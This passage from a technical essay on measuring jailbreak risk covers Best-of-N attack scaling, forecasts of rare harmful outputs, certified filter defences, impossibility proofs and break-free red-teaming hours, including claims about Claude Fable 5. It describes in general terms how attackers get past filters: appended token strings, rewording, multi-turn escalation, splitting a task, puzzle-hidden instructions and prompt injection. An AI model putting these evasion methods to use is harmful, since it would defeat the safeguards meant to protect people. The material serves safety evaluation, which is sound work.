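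These forecasts missed by 1.66 points on average, and the worst missed by about 6. A simpler method, which assumes each request's observed success rate is its true rate, missed by 12 points. That method predicts that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed, although a request with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 would also show no successes in 100 tries nine times out of ten.

The fitted values of α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. Making ten times as many tries cut the unbroken share by a factor of 1.4 at the lowest value and about 28 at the highest. Because of this difference, attacks can change rank as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack beat another on the first try but was behind by the fifteenth, and at 1,000 tries it trailed 75% to 93%.

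A developer can also use the calculation in reverse to estimate how many tries an attacker needs to break 95% of the requests. From 200 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Testing more requests generally improves the forecast more than making more tries at each, because the error in α comes largely from testing too few requests. When Feng and colleagues used 40 requests instead of 159, the average error of the forecast for 1,000 tries rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

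The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption, but it doesn't always fit: it passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, later tested it over a longer extrapolation, making 10,000 tries at each of 400 AdvBench requests on two small Qwen models and using the first 100 to forecast the results. The Beta forecasts of the unbroken share were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. Forecasts that assumed the logarithm of *p* roughly follows a bell curve were wrong by a factor of 1.2.

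According to Biroli, no fixed exponent exists. On the smaller model, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries, with no sign of levelling off. Most of these tests varied the request using a method that requires access to the model's internals. A human who checked a sample of the attempts that the main judge counted as successful on the smaller model agreed with only 14% of them. The absolute success rates therefore mean little, but the comparison between the two laws came out the same way with a stricter judge.

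### Forecasting from prompts that failed

Fitting a curve requires some successes, because if every try at every request fails, the best-fitting Beta curve is a flat line at zero, whatever the true risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts from failures by estimating the probability that a prompt will succeed, instead of recording whether it did. This distinguishes a prompt that works once in 10,000 tries from one that works once in a billion. Both will fail an ordinary test, but most of the danger comes from the first.

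The problem is to predict how effective the best of, say, 100,000 prompts will be when only 1,000 are available for testing. Engineers who design flood defences face the same problem when they have decades of records and must plan for a flood that comes once in a thousand years. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with it.

The method uses the largest values in the sample to estimate the shape of the distribution's upper end. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, roughly 1 in 1,000 of all possible prompts should be more effective than the best one, and roughly 1 in 100 more effective than the tenth best. The top ten therefore show the shape of the distribution between those two points. A theorem justifies extending the curve further. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of only three shapes after rescaling, whatever the rest of the distribution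 looks like. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises.

They gave each prompt a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the tiny probabilities. If *S*(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the Gumbel assumption means that for high scores

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative.

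They fitted this straight line to the ten highest scores. The highest score expected among *n* prompts is the value of ψ at which *S* equals 1/*n*, which is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Suppose the tenth best of 1,000 prompts works once in 100,000 tries (10^−5) and the best works once in 1,000 (10^−3). Going from the top 1 in 100 prompts to the top 1 in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by 3/5. If the trend follows a straight line, each further factor of ten multiplies it by 3/5 again. The best of 10,000 prompts should succeed with probability 10^−1.8, or 1.6%, and the best of 100,000 with probability 10^−1.08, or about 8%, compared with 0.1% for the best of the original 1,000.

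Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their two base versions, using 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To avoid sampling millions of replies, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

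A more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and checked each one for a keyword that would make it useful. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or 17 percentage points, and the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best prompt would work in more than half of attempts.

Sampling whole replies is slow when harmful ones are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to speed this up. They made an altered copy of the model that refuses less often, sampled replies from the copy, and weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the copy. If the original is 1,000 times less likely than the copy to produce a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a success. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities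 of around 1 in 10,000, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. The method requires the model's weights, which a developer has but most outside testers do not.

They also repeated 313 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, on five small open-weight models. Others had repeated plain requests to Llama 2, an older model, but far fewer times. When each model gave its most likely reply, Llama 3.1 8B replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo 3 7B to 0.3%. After 10,000 random samples per request, the judge had counted at least one harmful reply for 74% of the requests with Llama and 18% with Olmo.

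### What these forecasts support

All this evidence is about the same attack method, repeated more often against the same system. Within those limits, a developer who has measured 1,000 tries per request can make a useful forecast for 10,000, since forecasts over a tenfold range have usually missed by only a few percentage points. Over a hundredfold range, the Beta forecasts were off by nearly a factor of two. Jones and colleagues forecast over ranges of up to 900-fold, but these were ranges in the number of different prompts, and the errors were much larger. They expect the method to work for deployments with billions of queries, but nobody has tested it at that scale.

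A safety case will often need a more demanding forecast than this. For example, a developer who has made up to 1,000 attempts per request might project that 100,000 attempts would succeed on fewer than 5% of harmful requests. That projection covers 100 times as many attempts as the developer made, and its success rate is far below those in the published tests. In all 12 combinations that Feng and colleagues studied, attempts succeeded on at least 72% of requests within 1,000 tries, and the lowest final rate that Hughes and colleagues reported was 25%. Hughes and colleagues found an average forecast error of 4.6 percentage points across text, images and audio. An error of that size hardly matters for a forecast of 78%, but it is almost as large as a forecast of 5%.

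"The same system" also means the same safeguards. Hughes and colleagues turned off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would too. Their Gemini curve therefore can't support a claim about a product whose filter is always on.

### Errors that make a system look safer than it is

The most serious error is to assume that attackers learn nothing between tries, as every curve here does. When Hughes and colleagues added a second known method to theirs, they reached a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 274 tries instead of 6,000, an improvement that no amount of data on the original method would have predicted.

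Even a harmless-looking rewording of a request can change the curve. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to create jailbreaks. For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply within 100 tries for 11% of requests in their original wording and 61% in their most dangerous rewording. An attacker who notices which wording comes closest to producing a harmful reply and keeps using it will succeed more often than a forecast based on the original wording predicts.

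A curve with a fixed exponent makes a similar mistake if the true exponent keeps rising, as Biroli found, because it overestimates how many requests will remain unbroken. The forecasts by Feng and colleagues also mostly erred in this direction, with nine of the 12 too low and two too high.

Some methods can't forecast anything worse than what testers have already seen. Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, measured the risk from 30% of them and forecast the risk from the rest. They estimated the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds a risk threshold as 1 − *F*^*n*, where *F* is the share of measured prompts below the threshold. If no measured prompt exceeds the threshold, *F* is 1 and the forecast is zero for any *n*. The method worked well in their test, but the test was easy because both parts of the split contained rewordings of the same requests.

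Judges cause errors too. Missing half of the harmful replies at random has about the same effect as halving the number of tries, so in the worked example the success rate after 100 tries would appear as 77% instead of 84%. Testers may also stop at the first reply that the judge flags. If a human later decides that the reply was harmless, the request counts as unbroken although nobody finished testing it. Hughes and colleagues found that this had flattened some of their curves, which made it falsely appear that the attack had reached its limit.

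### Errors that make a system look weaker

Bans and rate limits reduce the number of tries an attacker gets, and a curve measured without them doesn't reflect this. Suppose a developer bans accounts after 50 tries. For a request that works once in 1,000 tries, an attacker with one account then has a 5% chance of success, compared with 63% if they could make 1,000 tries. The ban is less effective against easy requests. In the worked example, 50 tries are still enough to break 77% of the set. An attacker who can open 20 accounts also gets 1,000 tries despite the ban, so the developer can only claim the lower number if it has evidence that opening new accounts is hard. Patches also help the developer, since a campaign of 100,000 tries may take long enough that the system changes before it ends.

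The judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will record a success on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each, even if the model never gave harmful help. Someone has to check the flagged replies by hand, as Hughes and colleagues did. Otherwise, the curve at high numbers of attempts mostly reflects the judge's errors.

The Beta formula also implies that every request eventually breaks, but some may never break, for example because a filter blocks every version of them. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of requests is unbreakable, so the success rate levels off below 100%. That share is hard to estimate because limited testing can't distinguish unbreakable requests from ones that rarely break. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per try has a 99% chance of not breaking in 100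 tries, but will almost certainly break within 100,000. A developer who wants credit for unbreakable requests therefore needs a reason besides the test results to believe they exist.

Extreme value forecasts have so far tended to overestimate risk. Those by Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk of the worst prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

### Errors that can go either way

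The values of α and β depend on the set of test requests as well as on the model. The curve overstates real attackers' success if they mostly ask for things that the model refuses more firmly than the average test request, and understates it if they have found a topic that the model's training covers poorly. Jones and colleagues assume throughout that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt. They suggest building test sets from past usage, which would help more with ordinary users than with attackers who change what they send.

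The end of the curve also depends on very little data. In the extreme value example, the best of 1,000 prompts worked once in 1,000 tries, which led to a forecast of 8% for the best of 100,000. The forecast would have been 24% if that prompt had worked once in about 300 tries, and 2% if it had worked once in about 3,000. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes the forecast more stable, but it would still change with a new sample of prompts, because the top ten would be different.

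More attempts at the same requests don't remove this problem. Biroli shows that once an attack has succeeded on nearly every request in a test set, the few that remain determine the curve, and eventually only the hardest one does. With 400 requests and the smaller Qwen model, the curve described a single request after roughly 100 attempts. A different set of 400 would have had a different hardest request.

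## Mathematical guarantees and their limits

Success rates and curves are both based on attacks that someone ran. A certificate also covers inputs that nobody has tried, because it is a proof about every input in a defined set. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A proof can cover every way to add 20 tokens to the end of a request, even though a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 of them, far too many to test.

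### Checking a prompt with parts erased

Some automated jailbreaks add a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed a defence against them called erase-and-check. It needs a safety filter, which is a program that labels a text harmful or harmless, and a maximum number of tokens to erase, *d*. If the attacker can add tokens only at the end, the procedure is as follows:

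1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains, then erase the last two tokens, and so on up to *d*.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these texts.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker adds six tokens to it. After six erasures, the remaining text is exactly the original request, so the filter flags it and the system blocks the prompt. The same reasoning proves the guarantee for any addition of up to *d* tokens, whatever the tokens are and however the attacker found them.

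To find the certified detection rate, a developer therefore only has to run the filter on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as a filter, and it flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, so its certified rate is also 92%. An attacker can get the other 8% past the filter without adding anything to them. A smaller classifier, which the team trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. By the rule of three, that result still allows a miss rate of up to 2.5% on similar requests.

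The guarantee brings more false alarms, because each extra text checked is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. But the texts overlap, so their errors are not independent, and the two versions of the defence still passed 97% and 98% of harmless prompts with up to 20 tokens erased. Those prompts were clear questions written by ChatGPT, averaging about 14 tokens, so real users' prompts might trigger more false alarms.

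It also costs computation, which depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. For a 200-token prompt and up to six added tokens, the number of texts to check is:

| Where the added tokens can be | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,186 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 85 billion |

Even with very short prompts and the faster classifier, Kumar and colleagues needed 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens.

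### Voting on randomly altered copies

Randomised smoothing is a related method that runs the filter on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a version for images in 2019, which adds random noise to the pixels. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this doesn't carry over directly to text because tokens are separate symbols, so nobody can add a little noise to one. Versions for text hide or replace some of the tokens instead.

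In a simple version, the system hides each token in each copy of the prompt with a probability of 80%, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags at least half of the copies. Suppose the filter flags 95% of the copies of a harmful request, and an attacker then replaces two tokens. Both replacements are hidden in 0.8² = 64% of copies, where the filter's input is the same as it would be without the attack. The attack can change the result in at most the other 36%, so the filter still flags at least 95% − 36% = 59%. With three replacements, the guaranteed share falls to 46%, so the prompt is no longer guaranteed to be blocked.

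Hiding 90% of the tokens in each copy would extend the guarantee to five replacements, but only if the filter still flagged 95% of the copies. The developer has to estimate that percentage from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence.

More advanced mathematics doesn't extend the guarantee very far. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derived the best bound that the flagging rate alone can support. With GPT-4o as the filter and requests from AdvBench, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the prompt. With Llama 3 8B as the filter and replacements only in a region at the end, it covered an average of 6.41.

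Erase-and-check covers longer additions because it blocks a prompt after a single flag, whereas smoothing needs a majority. Kumar and colleagues proved that a majority vote over the same erased texts cannot cover additions longer than *d*/2. A single flag is enough because attackers have no reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful, so the guarantee only has to cover harmful prompts disguised as harmless ones.

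Chen and colleagues also found a reason not to rely on attack tests alone. Under a strong automated attack, models with ordinary defences refused at most 2% of 50 harmful requests, while models with randomised defences refused 62% to 88%. The researchers doubt that the randomised defences are that robust, arguing that 20 added tokens should be enough to change how a filter classifies a request and that randomness mostly made it harder for the attack program to find tokens that work. A failed attack gives only an upper limit on robustness and a certificate gives a lower limit, and for these defences the two limits are far apart.

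### The chance of a harmful reply to one prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of guarantee: a bound on the probability *p* that the model's reply to a single fixed prompt is harmful.

A model writes a reply one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. All possible replies therefore form a tree, and the probability of any one reply is the product of the probabilities along its branch. If a search finds some harmful replies, the sum of their probabilities is an exact lower bound on *p*, the total probability of a harmful reply, and needs no confidence level. The search uses the model's internal activations to guess which branches might turn harmful, and a bad guess wastes time but doesn't invalidate the bound.

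In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers gave the search and ordinary sampling 1,000 tokens each. Sampling produced no harmful replies, so its lower bound was zero. The search gave a lower bound of about 4 × 10^−7, or one reply in 2.4 million. The upper bound was 5.2%, an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound from about 70 harmless replies. The true probability of a harmful reply could lie anywhere between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

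The search improves only the lower bound because a few harmful branches can raise it. The method assumes that a reply that has become harmful stays harmful, so the search can stop there and count every continuation as harmful. To lower the upper bound by searching, it would have to examine nearly all the probability in the tree and find it harmless. If each token in a 128-token reply has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about one in 700,000, so finding it harmless barely lowers the upper bound. Sampling would require nearly nine million clean replies to bring the upper bound down to 4 × 10^−7.

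The method can therefore refute a claim of safety more easily than support one. If a developer claimed that this prompt draws a harmful reply less than once in a billion tries, the lower bound would prove the claim false. But the proof depends on how accurately the judge identifies harmful replies, and in most of the experiments the judge was a list of three keywords. A reply containing any of them counted as harmful even if it was useless. The bound also applies only to one prompt with fixed sampling settings, so it doesn't cover a version in which an attacker has changed a word.

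### Safety over a conversation

Attackers can also approach a harmful request over several messages. If a model's chance of staying safe in each turn is at least *p*, regardless of what happened in earlier turns, its chance of staying safe for *k* turns is at least *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.08 after 50, and a developer who wanted a guarantee of 0.9 could allow only two turns.

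Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, tried to slow this decline. They represent a conversation as a point in a mathematical space with a safe and an unsafe region. Each turn moves the point, and its next position depends only on its current position, the new message and the reply. They group conversations into a few clusters and bound the chance that a conversation stays safe, both within a cluster and when moving between clusters. They also define "safety persistence", meaning that, with probability at least β, a turn leaves the conversation safe and preserves a fixed share of its distance from the unsafe region.

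The reported lower bound on safety for GPT-4o is 0.55 after five turns and 0.32 after ten. For Llama 2 7B, it is 0.36 after five turns and 0.02 after twenty. In tests, the models stayed safe at rates above these bounds. For example, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations that gradually escalated towards a harmful request.

The improvement that Liu and colleagues claim from persistence is impossible under their own definitions. They say that persistence replaces *p*^*k* with the better bound β^*k* when β is larger than *p*. But β can never be larger, because it is a guaranteed minimum for the chance that a turn stays safe *and* keeps its distance, while *p* is the worst-case chance that it stays safe at all. In the experiments, the estimate of β was slightly higher than *p* for Llama 2 (0.79 against 0.78), but it was based on 100 sampled pairs of conversation state and message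 per cluster, and such a sample can easily miss the worst case.

The guarantee also covers only attackers who, at each turn, change at most five characters of a given reference message. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't formally cover gradual escalation, in which attackers write their own messages. They built the clusters from 500 safe conversations, which may not include the kinds of conversation that attackers create.

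### Outside the certified set

Someone who wants harmful help can reword the whole request. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested certified defences against this kind of attack. They sent six open-weight models 100 jailbreak prompts in ordinary, fluent language, mostly from public sources. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM, a smoothing defence that alters random characters. With erase-and-check, it was 13.2%, however much of the prompt the defence erased.

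These results are consistent with the proofs. Erase-and-check guarantees detection if erasing a few tokens uncovers a request that the filter recognises, and these prompts contained no such request. The averages also hide large differences between models. When undefended, four of the six models refused every prompt, while the other two complied with 24% and 56% of them. SmoothLLM raised the 24% rate to 38%.

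In a separate test, Pratap and colleagues spread requests over four turns while a monitor watched the conversation. The attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time, and every model sometimes gave harmful help, including the four that had refused all the single prompts. The attacks were not even adaptive, since the prompts were written without any of the defences in mind.

One possible answer is to define the certified set by meaning instead of wording. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried this with three classifiers for toxic text. A classifier turns each text into a list of numbers before deciding whether to flag it, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The researchers drew boxes around the numbers for 10,000 toxic texts and checked whether the classifier would flag every point inside. They only had to check the worst point in each box because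 the classifier's last step is a simple formula.

Every set of boxes the researchers tried contained points that the classifier would pass as harmless. Nobody knows whether any real text corresponds to those points, because the researchers couldn't turn them back into words. For the largest classifier, a single box captured only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing, so even a successful proof for that box would not have covered the other 77%.

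A guarantee is even harder to extend to tasks that a user splits up. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that a user can ask for several pieces in separate conversations, each acceptable on its own, and assemble them into something the provider would never have supplied in one answer. A filter can judge every piece correctly and still not prevent the harm. The user needs to know how the pieces fit together, which excludes some novices, although a model may explain that too. A provider can look for related requests across an account's history, but it can't see what the same person asks another company's model or an open-weight model run at home. A certificate for one system doesn't cover a task split across several systems.

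### Arguments that no filter can catch everything

Some researchers have argued that the gap can never be closed. Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No filter can therefore correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they note that detecting malicious software is hard in practice too.

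Their second argument applies to outputs of limited length. If a provider permits some outputs and forbids others, a code could match forbidden texts one-to-one with permitted texts, so any permitted text might be a forbidden one in disguise. If the provider must also forbid disguised versions, it has to forbid everything or permit everything.

This proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible code on request, that the user may have a code that the filter lacks, and that an output is unacceptable if it *could* be a disguised forbidden text. The last assumption is very strict, because almost any sentence could be code for something. The theorem rules out a useful filter that never lets disguised forbidden text through, but not one that stops 99.9% of the harmful outputs people actually try to obtain.

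Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography instead. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. A puzzle can hide a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks innocent. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter cannot detect it. They prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

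The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe, and that the filter is much faster than the model, which is usually true because a filter as slow as the model would be expensive to run. It also requires a model built to find these puzzles, solve them and follow the instructions inside. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks. They prove that a fast prompt filter cannot protect some models, but not that any model in use is one of them.

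A system could still catch a harmful reply after the model has written it. But Ball and colleagues prove that for every model there is a modified model, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the modified model's harmful outputs from the original's outputs, even if the filter uses more computation than the model. They construct this standard for the proof so that recognising harm requires solving a puzzle, and they accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Working weapon instructions in plain English are much closer to that easy case, at least for an expert judge.

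These theorems refute the claim that a good enough filter would make any model safe, whatever happens inside the model. They don't provide a success rate for attacks on a particular product, and they don't conflict with certificates for limited sets of inputs.

### What a narrow guarantee can support

Defenders of certificates reply that a narrow guarantee can support one of the many steps in a safety case. As Chen and colleagues put it, if a model is robust in the worst case within a threat model, no attack in that threat model can break it.

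A developer might claim that "no addition of up to 20 words to any of these requests can get it past the filter". The developer has 500 requests about pathogens, the filter flags all of them in plain form, and erase-and-check covers 40 tokens added at the end. Words often consist of more than one token, so even 40 tokens might not cover 20 long technical words. The developer should therefore state the claim in tokens and specify that the additions come at the end. The corrected claim holds for strings that attackers haven't yet invented, and after retraining the filter, the developer only has to check the 500 plain requests again.

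What attackers do next determines whether the safety case's conclusion depends on this guarantee. Suppose that 100 novices each try an added string first, which would work for half of them if the developer had no certified defence. Of those who fail, 60% then try a fluent jailbreak copied from a forum, which works one time in ten. Without the defence, 50 succeed at first and three more succeed later. With it, all 100 fail at first and six succeed later. If the safety case can tolerate up to ten successes, its conclusion holds only with the certificate.

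The conclusion also depends on the one-in-ten figure, which no certificate covers. If fluent jailbreaks worked half the time, 30 novices would succeed despite the certified defence. The developer has to estimate that rate by testing, and the estimate relies on the same assumptions about attackers as any other test result.

A guarantee can cover every possible user action if the product itself limits those actions. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that accepts or returns only texts from a list approved in advance. If a medical helpline can give only 2,000 approved answers, its staff can read all of them before release, and no rewording of a question can produce an answer outside that list. However, this restriction removes most of what makes a language model useful.

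## Red teams that adapt, and hours of testing without a break

A certificate covers only the attacks in its defined set, so developers also pay people to attack the whole system by any method they like. These testers act as adaptive attackers, who study the defence and keep changing their methods to find one that works. If they succeed, the developer learns of a weakness. Otherwise, the developer usually reports how many hours they spent, and readers have to work out what they can conclude from that number.

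### Attacks on 12 published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the 12 protect mainly against jailbreaks. The researchers tested the others against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or email to make a model that reads it act against its user. The defences include carefully worded standing instructions, training on known attacks, filters that screen text, and checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

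For each defence, the team chose whichever of its attack methods seemed most likely to succeed. Three of the four methods were automated, and each repeatedly proposed a prompt, scored the result and adjusted. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand so that a judge's mistakes would not inflate the results.

Three of the defences let through as few as 1% or 2% of attacks from fixed sets, but adapted attacks succeeded against all three at least 95% of the time. On HarmBench requests, the two jailbreak defences failed 98% and 100% of the time. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. One defence with a hidden check failed 76% of the time when the attack program had no information about the check, and 95% when it had full information.

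On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest participants collectively succeeded every time. If 500 people each have even a 1% chance of success, a break is nearly certain, as it is with 500 such tries at one request. The contest measured the best result from a crowd, so an average participant may have achieved very little.

### Judging a defence by its strongest attacker

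Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged by the most successful attack on it. An attacker chooses a method after seeing the defence and needs only one that works, so an average over weaker methods is irrelevant. Cryptographers have reasoned this way since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The researchers also assume that attackers have plenty of computing power, since a defence that a cluster of processors can beat in a day isn't secure in any strong sense. On this view, one successful adaptive attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a defence that survives an attack may still not be robust.

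A developer could object that a safety case doesn't have to cover every attacker. If its threat model includes only novices with a laptop and a few weeks, a success by professional researchers with large computing budgets is not direct evidence of what those novices could do. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not measure how hard each defence was to break. They also mostly tested defences one at a time, without the account bans and patches used with commercial products. However, they report that combining several filters did not stop their attacks.

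This objection holds only if the experts keep their jailbreaks to themselves. A novice who couldn't find a jailbreak can still use one that an expert has published. The attacker who matters for a safety case is therefore the strongest one whose methods reach the people in the threat model. A developer who wants to leave experts out has to show that their jailbreaks stay private, or that it patches them before novices can use them.

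### What clean hours prove

Suppose that testers attack a system for *T* hours and never find a universal jailbreak. The simplest model assumes that breaks arrive at a constant average rate of λ per hour, whatever has happened before. The chance of a clean record is then e^(−λ*T*). Setting it to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on λ:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*.

The rule of three applies here too, with hours in place of prompts. After 1,000 hours of testing without a break, the upper bound is 3 breaks per 1,000 hours, or about one every 330 hours.

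A safety case depends on the risk of future breaks. The chance of at least one break in the next *H* hours is 1 − e^(−λ*H*), which stays at or below 5% only if λ*H* is at most 0.051. Substituting the bound λ = 3/*T* gives *T* ≈ 58*H*. To keep the chance of a break to 5% at this level of confidence, a developer needs about 58 clean hours of testing for every hour of attack it expects.

| Clean hours of testing | Upper bound on breaks per 1,000 hours | Further hours of attack with at most a 5% chance of a break |
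|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 17 |
| 1,700 | 1.8 | 29 |
| 3,000 | 1.0 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 171 |
| 58,400 | 0.05 | 1,000 |

The hours in the last column are the combined hours of all attackers. If 100 people each spend ten hours a month attacking the system, that adds up to 1,000 hours, so the developer would need the record in the bottom row to cover even one month.

Littlewood and Strigini worked through this problem for software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose someone considers every failure rate equally plausible at the start, then sees a system run for *T* hours without a failure. They should put the chance of it surviving another *H* hours at *T*/(*T* + *H*). When *H* equals *T*, this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000.

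By this calculation, a 95% chance of survival takes 19*H* clean hours instead of 58*H*. The number is lower because this calculation averages over all possible rates, whereas the 58*H* figure uses the highest rate that the test hasn't excluded. Someone who already has good reason to expect a low rate can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from that reason, which needs its own evidence.

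Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) shows how quickly the required hours of testing become unachievable. Aviation standards aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. By the formula above, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies of the software in parallel would still take about 340 years.

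They also considered whether engineers could avoid the testing by combining several separately written programs. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 hours and fail independently, they will almost never fail together. But engineers would have to show that the failures are independent, and at such low rates that takes as much testing as before. Layered safeguards raise the same difficulty. If one attack in 100 gets past each of three filters, only one in a million gets past all three, as long as the filters' mistakes are unrelated. But an attacker looks for prompts that all three filters miss.

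An AI developer can accept far more than one break per billion hours, since a break is only one step towards harm. A large company has the means to accumulate tens of thousands of hours of testing without a break. The break-free records Anthropic has published so far cover a few thousand hours at most.

### The claim for Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with filters meant to block misuse of its strong hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an external bounty programme had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Taken at face value, this result matches the top row of the table. It is compatible with 3 breaks per 1,000 hours, and it supports a claim that the chance of a break is at most 5% only for the next 17 hours of similar effort.

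Most of those hours seem to have gone into testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had given similar safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a public contest in which participants made about 100,000 attempts against that model. Anthropic believed these attempts represented on the order of 1,000 hours, or an average of 36 seconds each. If the true average was half as long, the attempts took 500 hours and the bound doubles.

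A private contest against Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful. If each took as long as a public attempt, they total only 20 hours, and the upper bound for Fable 5 alone is 150 breaks per 1,000 hours. This figure is very rough because submissions may well take longer than attempts. Anthropic lists several reasons for caution, including that participants could not connect their own software to the model to automate their attacks or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a filter had blocked them.

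The launch announcement also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours, the institute's testers found a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a harmful task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task from start to finish. Participants in the public contest had spent an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks. The institute warned that its testing time does not measure how robust the safeguards are, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task. Its progress is still a reason to doubt that 1,000 hours of testing by contest participants is equivalent to 1,000 hours by experts.

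Anthropic expected only that the safeguards would withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Four experts working eight hours a day for five days would spend 160 hours on the attack. At the upper bound of 3 breaks per 1,000 hours, they would have a 38% chance of finding a break. The clean record therefore can't rule out that a determined team would break the system within a week.

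Anthropic later cited a larger total, thousands of hours across all its testers, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable*, which responded to a government order over a reported jailbreak. It also wrote that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. As of *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, it still knew of none. Adding up different testers' hours narrows the bound only if they attacked essentially the same system and could all have found the same kind of break.

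### One break in 3,700 hours

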